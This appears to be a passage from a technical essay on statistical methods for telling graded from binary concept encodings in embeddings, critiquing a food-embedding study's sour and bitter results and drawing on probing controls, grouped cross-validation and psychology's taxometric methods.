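Shuffling the labels shows how high a score can get when the labels have no real relation to the embeddings. Wei and colleagues test separation by drawing an axis and measuring the gap along it, then shuffling the labels, drawing a new axis and measuring again. The axis has to be redrawn after each shuffle because fitting it to the real labels inflates their score, and redrawing it inflates the shuffled scores in the same way. The p-value is roughly the share of 1,000 shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Unlike the ordinary Mann–Whitney p-value, it remains valid when the same items are used to build and test the axis.

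The choice of score affects what the test can detect. Wei and colleagues compared two groups with the same centre but differently shaped distributions. The difference was significant when they divided the gap by its standard error, but not when they used the gap alone. Full-data d has a similar denominator, so a shuffling test based on it might give a significant result if sour ingredients were more widely scattered than others, even if the two centroids coincided. It is safer to shuffle the labels and rerun the whole cross-validation each time, because held-out d averages zero when the centroids coincide.

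Another control replaces the concept with random values. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in the 16,384 activations at each layer of a chess-playing network. They also trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, to check that their method couldn't fit arbitrary values. As a second control, they trained probes on the raw board, because some concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, are easy to read from the pieces.

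*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents the best-known version of this control. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every distinct word got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared. They call the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task selectivity.

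| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

These accuracies come from held-out sentences, but most words in those sentences had also appeared in training. The probes could therefore predict random tags by memorising each word's tag, so holding out sentences did not protect against memorisation.

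*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. It adds that the best model for the control task memorises tags and guesses the most common one for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity could partly mean that the model represents word identity clearly. The control is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes.

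A researcher can also randomise the direction instead of the labels. Bassi and Tomar found the three main directions along which average activations vary with bracket depth. They then replaced each token's position along these directions with that of a token at another depth, which lowered the probe's accuracy in Gemma-2-2B by 34 percentage points. Doing the same along three random directions lowered it by 0.2 points.

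### Relatives on both sides of the split

As with the repeated words in Hewitt and Liang's data, a held-out item is not really new if the training data contain something nearly identical. Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding what will be new when someone uses the result, then splitting the data by that unit. For example, 600 brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 units if the aim is to predict something about new people. More folds or repeats do not help if recordings from the same person appear in both the training and test data.

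In FlavorGraph, the 138 original entries for beef are barely more alike than random ingredients, so any one of them provides little information about another. But a held-out entry has about 124 other beef entries in the training folds, and the little information each provides can add up.

Merging removes these entries but leaves other close relatives. Radzikowski and Chen compared 94 pairs of raw and processed forms of the same ingredient and found an average cosine of 0.54, about twice the random level. For zesting and juicing, it was above 0.70. Suppose lemon juice is in the held-out fold and lemon, which has a cosine of 0.70 with it, is in the training folds. In the full-data test, lemon juice pulls the axis towards itself because its dot product with itself is 1, which is 0.72 above the random level of 0.28. Lemon also pulls the axis towards lemon juice, because their dot product is 0.42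 above the random level. A single close relative can therefore bring back 58% (0.42/0.72) of the advantage that cross-validation was meant to remove.

Grouped folds solve this by keeping lemon, lemon juice and lemon zest in the same fold. Radzikowski and Chen shuffle individual ingredients, so their held-out scores may still be somewhat too high. The size of this error depends on how many ingredients have close relatives with the same label. Tests with shuffled labels need the same grouping. If the lemon products are all labelled Yes in the real data, they should also share a label in the shuffled data.

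Removing exact duplicates is a weaker precaution. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate chess positions before splitting the rest at random, but two positions from the same game could still end up on opposite sides of the split. This was probably not a serious problem, because they used about 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, so most games contributed only one or two.

### Steps and slopes both survive

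Cross-validation with grouped folds and suitable controls can show that a separation exists in new items. It does not show whether the encoding is graded or binary, because a gradient and a step can have the same d or rho.

New ingredients follow the same pattern as old ones whether the encoding is graded or binary, so more folds would not distinguish the two. Cross-validation does not remove confounds either. If the sour axis mostly separates fruit from other foods, it will do so for held-out fruit too.

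## Why failing one test and passing the other does not show a binary code

Radzikowski and Chen reach their conclusion about sour and bitter in three steps:

1. Along the axis from "none" to "very high", rho is −0.02 for sour and 0.03 for bitter, so the embeddings do not encode these tastes as linear gradients.
2. Along the axis from No to Yes, the two groups separate, with a d of 0.84 for sour and 0.91 for bitter.
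3. The embeddings therefore encode both tastes as binary signals.

Both correlations are tiny, and the test had enough power to detect larger ones. With 1,032 ingredients, the standard error of rho is about 0.03, so the upper limits of the 95% intervals are only 0.04 for sour and 0.09 for bitter. The separation is also real, since it holds under cross-validation.

Passing the separation test doesn't favour a binary code over a graded one, because graded concepts pass it too. That leaves the near-zero rho as the only evidence for a binary code. It supports that conclusion only if a binary code would produce a rho near zero and both tests measured the same property along the same direction.

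### What each code predicts

Radzikowski and Chen don't report how many ingredients have each sour or bitter rating, so the example below uses invented numbers. It has 1,032 items, and "Yes" means a rating in the top two levels.

| Level | Share | Items | Average rank, as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 722 | 0.35 |
| Low | 12% | 124 | 0.76 |
| Moderate | 8% | 83 | 0.86 |
| High | 6% | 62 | 0.93 |
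| Very high | 4% | 41 | 0.98 |

Suppose both tests use the same axis, d along it is 0.58 (the held-out value for sour and bitter), and the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1. In a binary code, the top two levels then lie 0.58 farther along the axis than the other three.

In a linear gradient, the step size has to be calculated from the gap between the No and Yes items. With the levels numbered 0 to 4, the No items average 0.31 and the Yes items 3.4, a gap of 3.09 steps. A step of 0.19 gives a d of 0.58, after allowing for the slightly wider spread within each group.

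For either code, the expected correlation in a large sample is

rho = 12 × Σ f_i f_j (R_i − R_j)(A_ij − ½) / √(1 − Σf³)

The first sum covers every pair of levels with i above j. Here f is the share of items at a level, and R is the average rank from the table. A_ij is the chance that an item at level i lies further along the axis than an item at level j. It equals Φ(gap/√2) when the two levels' means differ by "gap".

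Here Σf³ is 0.346, so the denominator is 0.809. For "low" against "none" in the gradient, A is 0.553. This pair contributes 12 × 0.12 × 0.70 × 0.41 × 0.053 / 0.809 = 0.027. The next table gives the other contributions.

| Pairs of levels | A, binary | Adds to rho | A, gradient | Adds to rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and none | 50% | 0 | 55% | 0.027 |
| Moderate and none | 50% | 0 | 61% | 0.045 |
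| High and none | 66% | 0.057 | 66% | 0.056 |
| Very high and none | 66% | 0.042 | 70% | 0.053 |
| All pairs without "none" | | 0.007 | | 0.006 |
| Total | | 0.11 | | 0.19 |

Nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from the "low" and "moderate" items. The total for the binary code is more than three standard errors above zero, and the total for the gradient is six above. The binary prediction doesn't depend much on the invented shares. With 90% of items at "none" and 5% labelled Yes, the prediction would still be 0.09.

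If the yes-or-no answers match the top two ratings and both tests use the same axis, a binary code should pass the ordinal test weakly, with a rho above zero. The held-out values are 0.01 for bitter and −0.04 for sour, about three and five standard errors below that prediction.

A rho of zero does not favor the binary code, even though it is closer to the 0.11 expected from that code than to the 0.19 expected from a graded one. The comparison assumes one common axis, and under that assumption neither code fits. If the axes can differ, a graded code could also produce a low rho. When noise is equal in all directions, rho falls roughly in proportion to the cosine between the axis used and the right one. A gradient measured along an axis with a cosine of 0.57 would therefore also give 0.11, and a worse axis would give less.

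The results for the 6,653 original entries, before merging, are harder to interpret because two of Radzikowski and Chen's tables seem to give different values for the same quantity. The table of ordinal results gives a rho of 0.08 for sour and 0.09 for bitter. The standard error is only 0.012 with that many entries, so these would be weak but definite correlations, not far from what a binary code predicts. The table of binary results gives 0.00 for sour and 0.04 for bitter.

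At least four things could push rho towards zero whether the code is graded or binary, and more than one may be at work.

### Too few ingredients at the top

The top level of the sour and bitter scales may contain almost no items, in which case the ordinal axis's direction is largely random.

The size of the effect depends on the effective number of dimensions, D. If a tenth of ingredients are sour, the scores for sour imply a D of about 20. The cosine between the estimated axis and the true one is then roughly

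gap / √(gap² + 20 × (1/n_top + 1/n_none))

where "gap" is the true distance between the two ends in standard deviations, and the n's are the numbers of items at each end. The last row below moves all but five of the "very high" items down to "high".

| Axis | Rho, binary | Rho, gradient |
|---|---|---|
| True axis | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| "None" to 41 "very high" items | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| "None" to 5 "very high" items | 0.03 | 0.08 |

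With five items at the top level, bitter's result of 0.01 is typical of a binary code but only about two standard errors below the prediction for a gradient. Sour's −0.04 is further from both, so a nearly empty top level would explain much of that result but perhaps not all of it.

Counting the ingredients at each level would show whether this problem exists. If it does, pooling "high" and "very high" at the upper end of the axis should help. In the invented data, the resulting axis would have a rho of about 0.08 for a binary code and 0.15 for a gradient.

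### Ratings and answers that disagree

The ratings were for an ingredient's inherent taste and the yes-or-no answers for its typical use, so the two sets of labels may disagree, but only a very large disagreement could explain the result alone. In the invented data, the average rank by rating is 0.95 for Yes items and 0.45 for No items, a difference of 0.50. With a binary code, rho is proportional to this difference, so for rho to fall from 0.11 to 0.03, the difference would have to shrink to 0.14. About seven in ten of the Yes items would need ratings no higher, on average, than those of the No items. It seems unlikely that Gemini was so inconsistent about sourness, although a smaller disagreement could add to the other problems.

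Repeating the yes-or-no test with labels made by applying a cutoff to the ratings would help show whether the wording of the questions caused the different results. If the separation disappeared, the wording would be the likely cause. If it stayed at around 0.58, the wording could not explain why rho is near zero.

### Another taste that pulls the axis

The two axes can also differ because the most sour ingredients share another property besides sourness. Suppose the moderately sour ingredients are mostly fruit, which goes into sweet dishes, and the most sour ones are mostly vinegars and pickles, which go into savoury dishes. In the invented means below, one direction encodes sourness as a perfect gradient, and a perpendicular direction encodes savouriness.

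| Level | Sourness | Savouriness | Position from "none" to "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| High | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Very high | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |

The ordinal axis runs halfway between the two directions. Along it, the rise in sourness from "none" to "high" exactly cancels the fall in savouriness. With the shares and noise from before, rho drops from 0.19 to 0.08. But the yes-or-no axis hardly changes. Among the Yes items, the savoury vinegars and the less savoury fruit nearly balance, so the Yes and No centroids differ by 3.09 in sourness and only 0.11 in savouriness. The groups separate with a d of about 0.58, so a perfect gradient passes the binary test here but nearly fails the ordinal one.

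Radzikowski and Chen suggest something similar when discussing future work. They write that the overlap between the umami and salty axes "suppresses the sour signal". They don't test this, and it would also require the sour axis to overlap with those two. The yes-or-no axis for sour does so to some extent, with a cosine of −0.33 with the salty axis and −0.30 with the umami axis. If the overlap does suppress a sour signal, the low rho results from how the axis was drawn, which undermines the case for a binary code.

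The most direct check is the cosine between the two sour axes, which Radzikowski and Chen don't report. For sour and bitter, their cosines between tastes use only the yes-or-no axes. A low cosine would mean the two tests used different directions, though it could also come from too few ingredients at the top.

Partial correlation can help tell these causes apart. Suppose that projections onto the salty axis correlate at −0.3 with sour ratings and at 0.5 with projections onto the ordinal sour axis. If the plain correlation between sour ratings and sour projections is zero, the partial correlation controlling for salty projections is 0.15/√(0.91 × 0.75) = 0.18, close to what the gradient predicts. Radzikowski and Chen give partial correlations for sweet and umami but not for sour or bitter.

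### An order that doubles back

The levels may also lie in order along a curve, though not every curve would produce a rho near zero. With the same shares and noise, the three-quarter circle from the table of shapes would still produce a rho of about 0.18.

A more extreme bend could cause an embedding to fail one test and pass the other. If the most sour ingredients were back near the ones that aren't sour, the two ends of the axis would almost coincide, and its direction would be mostly noise. The yes-or-no axis could still pick up the "high" items off to one side. This might happen if, say, cooks added small amounts of vinegar or citric acid to all kinds of dishes but used moderately sour fruit mainly in desserts.

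The distances between the five centroids would show such a bend. In a linear gradient, "none" is further from "very high" than from any other level. In a binary code, "none" is about equally far from every level above the step. If the order doubles back, "none" is closer to "very high" than to some of the levels in between. With few items at the top, these distances would need correcting, because noise makes a small group's centroid look further from everything else.

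### Radzikowski and Chen's reading

Radzikowski and Chen write in their list of limitations that the ordinal test assumes taste intensity varies linearly along a single axis. They take the binary results as evidence that sour and bitter violate this assumption and have a "non-linear" encoding.

Saying the encoding is nonlinear is a weaker claim than saying it is binary, and easier to defend, since a curve would be nonlinear without being binary. But a rho near zero is not a typical sign of nonlinearity, because rho measures only order and even a noisy step should score above zero. A rho near zero means that the ratings are not in order along that particular axis. With too few ingredients at the top of the scale, even a linear gradient could give nearly the same result.

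Radzikowski and Chen also acknowledge that yes-or-no labels "collapse intensity variation within the 'yes' group", and suggest that a larger vocabulary would allow finer divisions. This limits their conclusion, because a test that treats differences among the Yes ingredients as noise can't show that sourness has no degrees. A larger vocabulary would make the estimates more precise, but the 1,032 ingredients already have five-level ratings. Radzikowski and Chen could have used these ratings to calculate the average position of each level along the yes-or-no axis.

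### Moisture, hardness and fattiness

Whether a texture is classed as graded or binary depends even more on which test the study presents as the main result. Radzikowski and Chen rated all the ingredients on an ordered scale for hardness, crunchiness, chewiness, moisture and fattiness, then also asked for yes-or-no answers, "following the same rationale as for sour and bitter". They present all five as binary and describe viscosity as the only texture with a robust gradient.

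But three of the binary textures also have ordinal correlations elsewhere in the study:

| Concept | Rho | Presented as |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.39 | gradient |
| Moisture | 0.38 | binary |
| Processing | 0.37 | gradient |
| Hardness | 0.23 | binary |
| Fattiness | 0.22 | binary |
| Bitter | 0.03 | binary |
| Sour | −0.02 | binary |

The figure for moisture appears in the comparison with laboratory data. The figures for hardness and fattiness appear in a discussion of finding a vegan substitute for parmesan, which would need to score high on both. Finding one requires knowing how hard and how fatty a candidate is, not just whether it is hard or fatty.

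Moisture has a higher rho than processing, yet the study counts processing as a gradient. Even hardness and fattiness have rhos about seven standard errors above zero. The study calls sour and bitter binary because they had no ordinal correlation, and that reason does not apply to these textures. The abstract is also inconsistent about tastes, since it includes "the five basic tastes" among the gradients and then lists sour and bitter as binary in the next sentence.

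These correlations don't show that the textures are graded either. If the five moisture levels were equally common and the top three counted as moist, a binary code with moisture's held-out d of 1.00 would have an expected rho of 0.38, which matches the reported value. The match depends on invented shares, but it shows that moving moisture to the list of gradients would be no better supported than leaving it where it is.

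For sour and bitter, the ordinal result is at least different from the one for sweet. For moisture, there is no difference to explain.

### The May 2026 models

Radzikowski and Chen tested all five basic tastes again in their May 2026 follow-up, but only as continuous quantities. The three new models were trained on different walks. Cooc's walks follow links between ingredients that appear together in recipes, Chem's follow links through shared flavour compounds, and Core's combine the two.

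Chem's average taste correlation of 0.47 suggests some order in sour or bitter. So does Core's average of 0.42, because if both tastes were at zero, the other three would have to average 0.70, which is unlikely. For Cooc, whose average is 0.32, the other three would have to average only 0.53. That is conceivable, so the question stays open for that model. Chem also had the highest correlation of the three models for every individual taste.

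The improvement may come partly from aroma. The walks for Core and Chem sort flavour compounds into 15 categories, which include "citrus" and "fruity" but not the tastes themselves. Lemons and limes share citrus compounds, so a model could place them together and get a better sour score without representing sourness itself.

The follow-up did not repeat the yes-or-no test for any taste, so it doesn't show whether sour and bitter would still look binary in the new models. The average correlation of 0.47 doesn't show that they are graded either, since a single step can produce a higher correlation. Still, Radzikowski and Chen now treat bitterness as a matter of degree, at least for practical purposes. Their first study classed both fatty and bitter as binary, but they now give "fatty, fermented, bitter, high-protein" as examples of axes along which a tool could place an ingredient.

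The Decoder's *Ask AI what goes with chicken and the answer depends on whether* reports that the weights and datasets are now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Radzikowski and Chen's Hugging Face page links to three models and one dataset. Other researchers can rate the ingredients once, convert those ratings to Yes and No, and compare the graded and binary axes directly. But a result from the new models would not settle what FlavorGraph encodes, because they learned from different recipes and a different vocabulary.

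## Tests that tell a step from a slope

A step and a slope differ in where the middle levels lie, and neither rho nor d measures those levels separately. The following protocol does, and it needs only one ordered rating per item:

1. Rate every item once on the ordered scale, and make the Yes and No groups by cutting that scale.
2. Divide the items into folds, with close relatives in the same fold. For each fold, use only the other folds to draw three axes: one from the extreme levels, one from the No and Yes groups, and one by regression on all the levels.
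3. Compare the three axes by their cosines.
4. Project the held-out items, and plot the mean at each level with a 95% interval.
5. Check where the middle levels fall on the axis drawn from the extremes alone.
6. Compare a flat line, a single step, a straight line and a free rising curve by their error on held-out items.
7. Correlate level with projection inside the Yes group, and do the same inside the No group.

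The worked example uses the invented data from the previous section. The top two of five levels count as Yes, and d is 0.58 whether the code is a step or a slope.

### Full-data axes can create a step

Measuring items along an axis built from those same items inflates the score and changes the shape of the result. Each item's pull on an axis from No to Yes is about equally strong whatever its level. For sour, the pull adds a jump of about 0.26 between the groups, the difference between the full-data and held-out d. If the true means were 0, 0.19, 0.38, 0.56 and 0.75, the full-data means would be about 0, 0.19, 0.38, 0.82 and 1.01. A perfect slope would therefore appear to have a step where the researcher cut the scale. Shuffled labels would also give a clean step, even though they carry no information about the concept.

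An axis drawn from the two extreme levels pushes only those levels outwards. In the invented data, the moderate level of a true slope would then fall about 0.3 of the way from "none" to "very high", when it should be halfway.

### Comparing the three axes

Every axis contains sampling error, so the cosines stay below 1 even when all three axes estimate the same direction. The scores for sour roughly imply that ingredients vary equally in 20 directions. If they do, the extremes axis and the yes-or-no axis in the invented data should have a cosine between 0.8 and 0.9. With only five ingredients at the top level, it would be about 0.4. A researcher can find the expected value for any data set by simulating items with one true axis and the same group sizes. Only a cosine well below that value suggests that the tests are measuring different things.

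Regression, like a logistic probe, gives less weight to noisy directions, so its direction can differ from a centroid axis even when both track the same concept. In the earlier example of embeddings with two correlated numbers, the difference of means and the better separating direction have a cosine of 0.78. A fairer comparison for the centroid axes is a weighted sum of all the embeddings, with each item weighted by its level minus the average level. This sum uses every level but does not adjust for noise.

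Two axes can also have a low cosine and still rank items similarly, as the two age axes of Sonthalia and colleagues did.

### The moderate level has most of the information

The table gives the means that each code predicts, and the width of the 95% interval around each mean.

| Level | Items | Step | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 722 | 0 | 0 | ±0.07 |
| Low | 124 | 0 | 0.19 | ±0.18 |
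| Moderate | 83 | 0 | 0.38 | ±0.22 |
| High | 62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | ±0.25 |
| Very high | 41 | 0.58 | 0.75 | ±0.31 |

The gap between "moderate" and "none" is 0.38 for a slope and zero for this step. Its standard error is 0.12, so the two predictions are just over three standard errors apart, and a test at the 5% level would detect the slope about 90% of the time. At "low", the predictions are 1.9 standard errors apart. The top two levels hardly help distinguish the slope from the step, because the two codes were set up to have the same d. Each ingredient counts once in these intervals, however often the researcher repeats the folds.

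A plot of the means can reveal plateaus even when rho is high. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a language model chose a number in response to each of ten words for intensity, from "slightly" to "dramatically". Rho between the expected order of the words and the model's numbers was 0.845. But the model's median answer was 0.50 for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and the ten words produced only five different medians. This experiment measured the model's output, not its embeddings, but rho can be high despite plateaus in either.

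Radzikowski and Chen plot the projections level by level for sweet, salty and umami. For sour and bitter, the two tastes in dispute, they plot only the Yes and No groups and omit the middle levels. They also plot the five nutritional quantities by thirds and report that the low, middle and high groups lie in order. They didn't use the middle third to draw the axis, so its position is evidence for a slope. However, a step halfway up the scale would also produce this order, because it would split the middle third in two and put its average between the others. Ten groups would be more informative than three. With 712 ingredients, each group would have about 71, and its mean would have a standard error of 0.12 standard deviations.

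The extremes axis gives the same kind of evidence but is built without the middle levels, which is why an axis built from two example faces could provide evidence about the ages between them. The test measures how far along the line from "none" to "very high" a middle level falls. For "moderate", the expected value is 0.5 for a slope and 0 or 1 for a step, depending on which side of "moderate" the step falls. Even if the axis pointed in exactly the right direction, a true slope in the invented data would have a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.9, which only just excludes the step values of 0 and 1.

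Rating errors can make a step look like a slope, because a rating level that includes ingredients from both sides of the model's border has an intermediate average. For a step to produce the full slope in the table, about a third of the "low" ingredients and two thirds of the "moderate" ones would have to lie above the model's border. Errors on that scale seem unlikely for lemons, but fewer errors would still blur a step.

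### Comparing four curves

Readers can see the pattern they hope for in a plot, so the next test fits four curves to the same projections. A flat line predicts the same value for every item. A single step predicts one value below a cutoff and another above it, and the cutoff can lie between any two adjacent levels. A straight line rises by the same amount from each level to the next. The free rising curve starts from the mean projection at each level. Wherever a level's mean is lower than the previous level's, the fit replaces both with their weighted average, repeating this until the curve never falls.

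All four curves should be fitted to held-out projections, because the training projections contain the artificial jump. Each curve's squared error is then measured on ingredients that a second split kept out of the fitting. The table shows how much error the best possible version of each curve would have beyond the noise.

| Curve | Added error if the code is a step | Added error if the code is a slope |
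|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Step between "moderate" and "high" | 0 | 1.3% |
| Best single step | 0 | 0.8% |
| Straight line | 0.9% | 0 |
| Free rising curve | 0 | 0 |

The differences are small because most of the variation is between ingredients at the same level, which no curve can predict. Estimating a curve from limited data adds about 0.1% to the error for each number fitted, so the free curve can add as much as 0.5%. It will usually do slightly worse than whichever simpler curve is right.

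If the code is a slope, the step that fits it best is between "low" and "moderate", not at the researcher's Yes/No cut. Summed over all 1,032 ingredients, the line's squared error is lower than this step's by an average of 7.8 times the noise variance, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The step would therefore fit better by chance roughly one time in ten. Testing only the step at the Yes/No cut makes the evidence for a slope look stronger than it is.

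A more sensitive test puts the step and the line into one model and checks whether each improves the fit when added to the other. If the code is a slope, adding a line to the best step is expected to improve the fit by 2.8 standard errors, which gives the test about 80% power. If the code is a step, adding the right step to a line is expected to improve the fit by 3.1 standard errors. The threshold should be somewhat stricter if the researcher picked the best of four possible steps.

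### Numbers on either side of ten

The combined model allows for a third answer, a slope with a step in it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), the closest thing to this test in language models, found that pattern. It tested whether models represent the change from one-digit to two-digit numbers as a border. Psychologists call a similar effect in people categorical perception. For example, two sounds on either side of the border between "b" and "p" seem more different than two sounds that are equally far apart on the same side.

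Cacioli put each number from 4 to 20 into several sentences, averaged the model's activations for it, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. A continuous prediction set each distance equal to the difference between the numbers' logarithms. A rival prediction added 1 to that distance when one number was below ten and the other was ten or above, which is enough to put 9 and 10 further apart than 4 and 9. Yet in all six models, and in every layer of the main analysis, the rank order of the measured distances matched the rival prediction more closely. In a regression on the same distances, crossing ten explained another 5–27% of the variance, depending on the model, beyond what the logarithms explained.

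The controls make this more convincing. When Cacioli moved the supposed border to 15, the continuous prediction fitted better in all six models. It also fitted better for temperatures, where Cacioli put the border between cold and hot at about 22°C. At 100, where a third digit appears, the advantage of the bonus was about 4 to 13 times as large as at 10. The regression's p-values are less reliable because the 136 pairs are not independent. They come from only 17 numbers, each of which appears in 16 pairs.

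Another advantage of the method is that it needs no axis. It would work equally well for sourness. If crossing from "moderate" to "high" adds distance beyond the difference in level, the code has a jump there. The result for numbers shows why a protocol shouldn't force a choice between a step and a slope. The hidden states order the numbers by size and also mark the border, so "binary" and "linear gradient" would each leave out half of the result.

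### Inside the Yes group and the No group

If the embedding encodes a pure step at the researcher's cut, level and projection should be unrelated inside each group. Correlating the two among the Yes ingredients tests this, but with very little power in the invented data. Under a slope, "very high" lies only 0.19 beyond "high", with a standard error of 0.20, so the test would detect the difference about 15% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about nine times as many ingredients, or roughly 930 with a Yes. A correlation near zero inside the Yes group is therefore only weak evidence for a step.

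The No group is much more useful because it contains 929 ingredients across three levels. If the encoding is a slope, the expected rise from "none" through "low" to "moderate" is 3.6 standard errors, which the test would detect about 95% of the time.

The yes-or-no axis treats all No ingredients alike, so the pull towards the No end affects each level about equally and can't create an order among them. Shuffling the levels within the No group leaves the axis unchanged, so a valid p-value is easy to calculate. Radzikowski and Chen could run this comparison on their existing data in minutes.

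A step can also produce a rise inside the No group. If the model's border lies between "low" and "moderate", the moderate ingredients will sit among the Yes ingredients, and the correlation will be positive even without a slope. Ruling this out requires the combined model from the previous test.

### Why a histogram seldom helps

A binary code can produce a histogram of projections with only one hump. For two equally large groups with bell-shaped noise of equal width, two humps appear only when d, the distance between the group centres in standard deviations, is greater than 2. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its centre and upwards beyond that. The midpoint between the groups is d/2 from both centres, so the combined curve dips there only if d/2 is more than 1.

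Unequal groups must be even further apart to produce two humps. If one ingredient in ten is sour, the smaller hump appears only when d exceeds about 3.3. The largest d in the food study is 1.26, for hardness on the full data, so under this model none of its histograms should have two humps, even if every code were a perfect step.

Formal tests run into the same limit. The best known is Hartigan's dip test. As *Z-Dip* (2025) defines it, the statistic is

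dip = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) is the share of items with a projection of at most x, and G is any distribution with a single hump. A large dip means that no one-humped distribution comes close to the data. Since two groups with a d of 0.58 form a single hump, the dip test can't detect them however many items there are.

The dip test can also miss real humps. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (2026) warns that it works best when the humps are symmetric. Along one direction with unequal humps, the dip test gave p = 0.234, while Silverman's test gave p < 0.002. Silverman's test measures how much the histogram must be smoothed to leave a single hump.

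### Mixture models

Mixture models can in principle find two groups that overlap so heavily that the histogram has only one hump. The method compares how well one bell curve and the sum of two fit the histogram, and tests whether the second curve improves the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. But at the separations found for sour and bitter, the groups overlap too much to detect with 1,032 ingredients. With a d of 0.58 and a tenth of the ingredients in the Yes group, the combined distribution would have a skewness of about 0.01, and the standard error for 1,032 ingredients is 0.08. Detecting that much skewness reliably would take about 260,000 ingredients.

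Mixture models can also find groups that don't exist, because two bell curves fit any skewed distribution better than one. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) tried several methods on simulated language-model data in which the response to a dose was either graded or switched between two states. The dip test raised no false alarms in 12,000 graded datasets but detected only 18 of 600 two-state ones. A rule for choosing the number of components selected two in 412 of the two-state datasets, but also in 5,577 graded ones, at settings where items differed from each other or the data were skewed. The procedure the paper audited detected 599 of the 600 with no false alarms, so the two standard methods performed poorly even though the data contained enough information to distinguish the two cases.

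*Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (Sbailò and Ghiringhelli, 2023) applies mixture models to learned representations in a case where the answer is much clearer. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli trained image classifiers with a strong penalty on the squared length of the embedding. The penalty pulls all embeddings towards zero, while the classification task pushes different classes apart. The result was a nearly perfect binary code, in which each number in the embedding took one of two values on opposite sides of zero. To check this, they fitted two bell curves to the values of each number. The histograms have two narrow peaks, each containing several whole classes. An embedding trained on recipes has no such penalty, and nothing in the food data resembles this pattern.

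### Psychology's taxometric methods

Psychologists have a similar problem with diagnoses. A condition such as autism might be a real category, or it might be the far end of a trait that everyone has to some degree. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to tell these apart. These methods use the relationships between several measurements, called indicators, which a single histogram can't show.

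*Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* uses three of these methods:

- MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut") sorts people by one indicator, splits them at every possible point, and calculates the difference between the two sides on another indicator. If there are two categories, the difference peaks at the best dividing line.
- MAXEIG ("maximum eigenvalue") sorts people by one indicator and measures how strongly the other indicators vary together within a series of overlapping windows. If there are two categories, this also peaks.
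- L-Mode ("latent mode") combines all the indicators into one score and checks whether its distribution has two humps.

The peak in MAXEIG comes from mixing. Suppose that two indicators are unrelated within each category, but that both have higher averages in one category than in the other. In a window where a share p of the people belongs to the higher category, the covariance between the indicators is

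p(1 − p) × Δ₁ × Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the gaps between the categories on the two indicators. The covariance is zero where everyone belongs to the same category and highest where the window is half and half. If the trait is a continuous dimension, there is no such mixing, and the curve usually has no peak.

Real curves are rarely so clear, so researchers compare them with simulations. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* describes the usual procedure. The researchers simulate one categorical and one dimensional population of 100,000, both with the same skewness and correlations as the real data. They draw 100 samples from each, and measure how far the real curve lies from the simulated ones. The comparison curve fit index is then

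CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitCat)

where FitDim is the distance from the dimensional curve and FitCat the distance from the categorical curve. According to *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, values above 0.5 favour categories and values below 0.5 favour a dimension, but anything between 0.4 and 0.6 is ambiguous. An official "ambiguous" zone is something that tests of embeddings could usefully copy.

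No published study seems to have applied taxometric methods to a learned embedding, and the food data would be a poor place to start because its indicators separate the supposed groups too weakly. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* follows the convention that each indicator should separate the groups with a d of at least 1.25, but the highest held-out d in the food study is 1.00, for moisture. A d of 1.25 produces a covariance peak of 0.39. With a d of 0.58, the peak would be 0.08, which noise and other correlations could easily hide.

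The method also needs several indicators of the same concept. Projections from separately trained embeddings might work, but if they all respond to fruit, the test could find a real category that isn't sourness.

Research in psychology suggests more generally that the choice of items can affect whether a test finds categories. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 taxometric studies of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment. In many of them, researchers had recruited people with and without a diagnosis separately and merged the two samples. Where this or something similar had probably happened, 65% of the analyses found categories, compared with 15% of the others.

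Toffalini and colleagues then simulated a purely continuous trait. They drew 1,000 people from the general population, added another 1,000 from the top 1%, and ran the tests on the combined sample. Across 1,000 repetitions, the CCFI had a median of 0.88 and never fell below 0.80. Comparing mixture models also favored two groups by a wide margin. When all 2,000 people came from the general population, the median CCFI was 0.47 and the mixture model comparison favored a single group.

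The same thing can happen with embeddings when a researcher fills a data set with clear examples. A list of names with few unisex ones, like the one Grand and colleagues used, can make the encoding look more categorical than it is. Comparing the means at each level is less prone to this problem, because adding more "very high" ingredients makes the estimate of that level's mean more precise without shifting it, as long as the added ingredients are typical of the level.

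### Urgency in patients' questions

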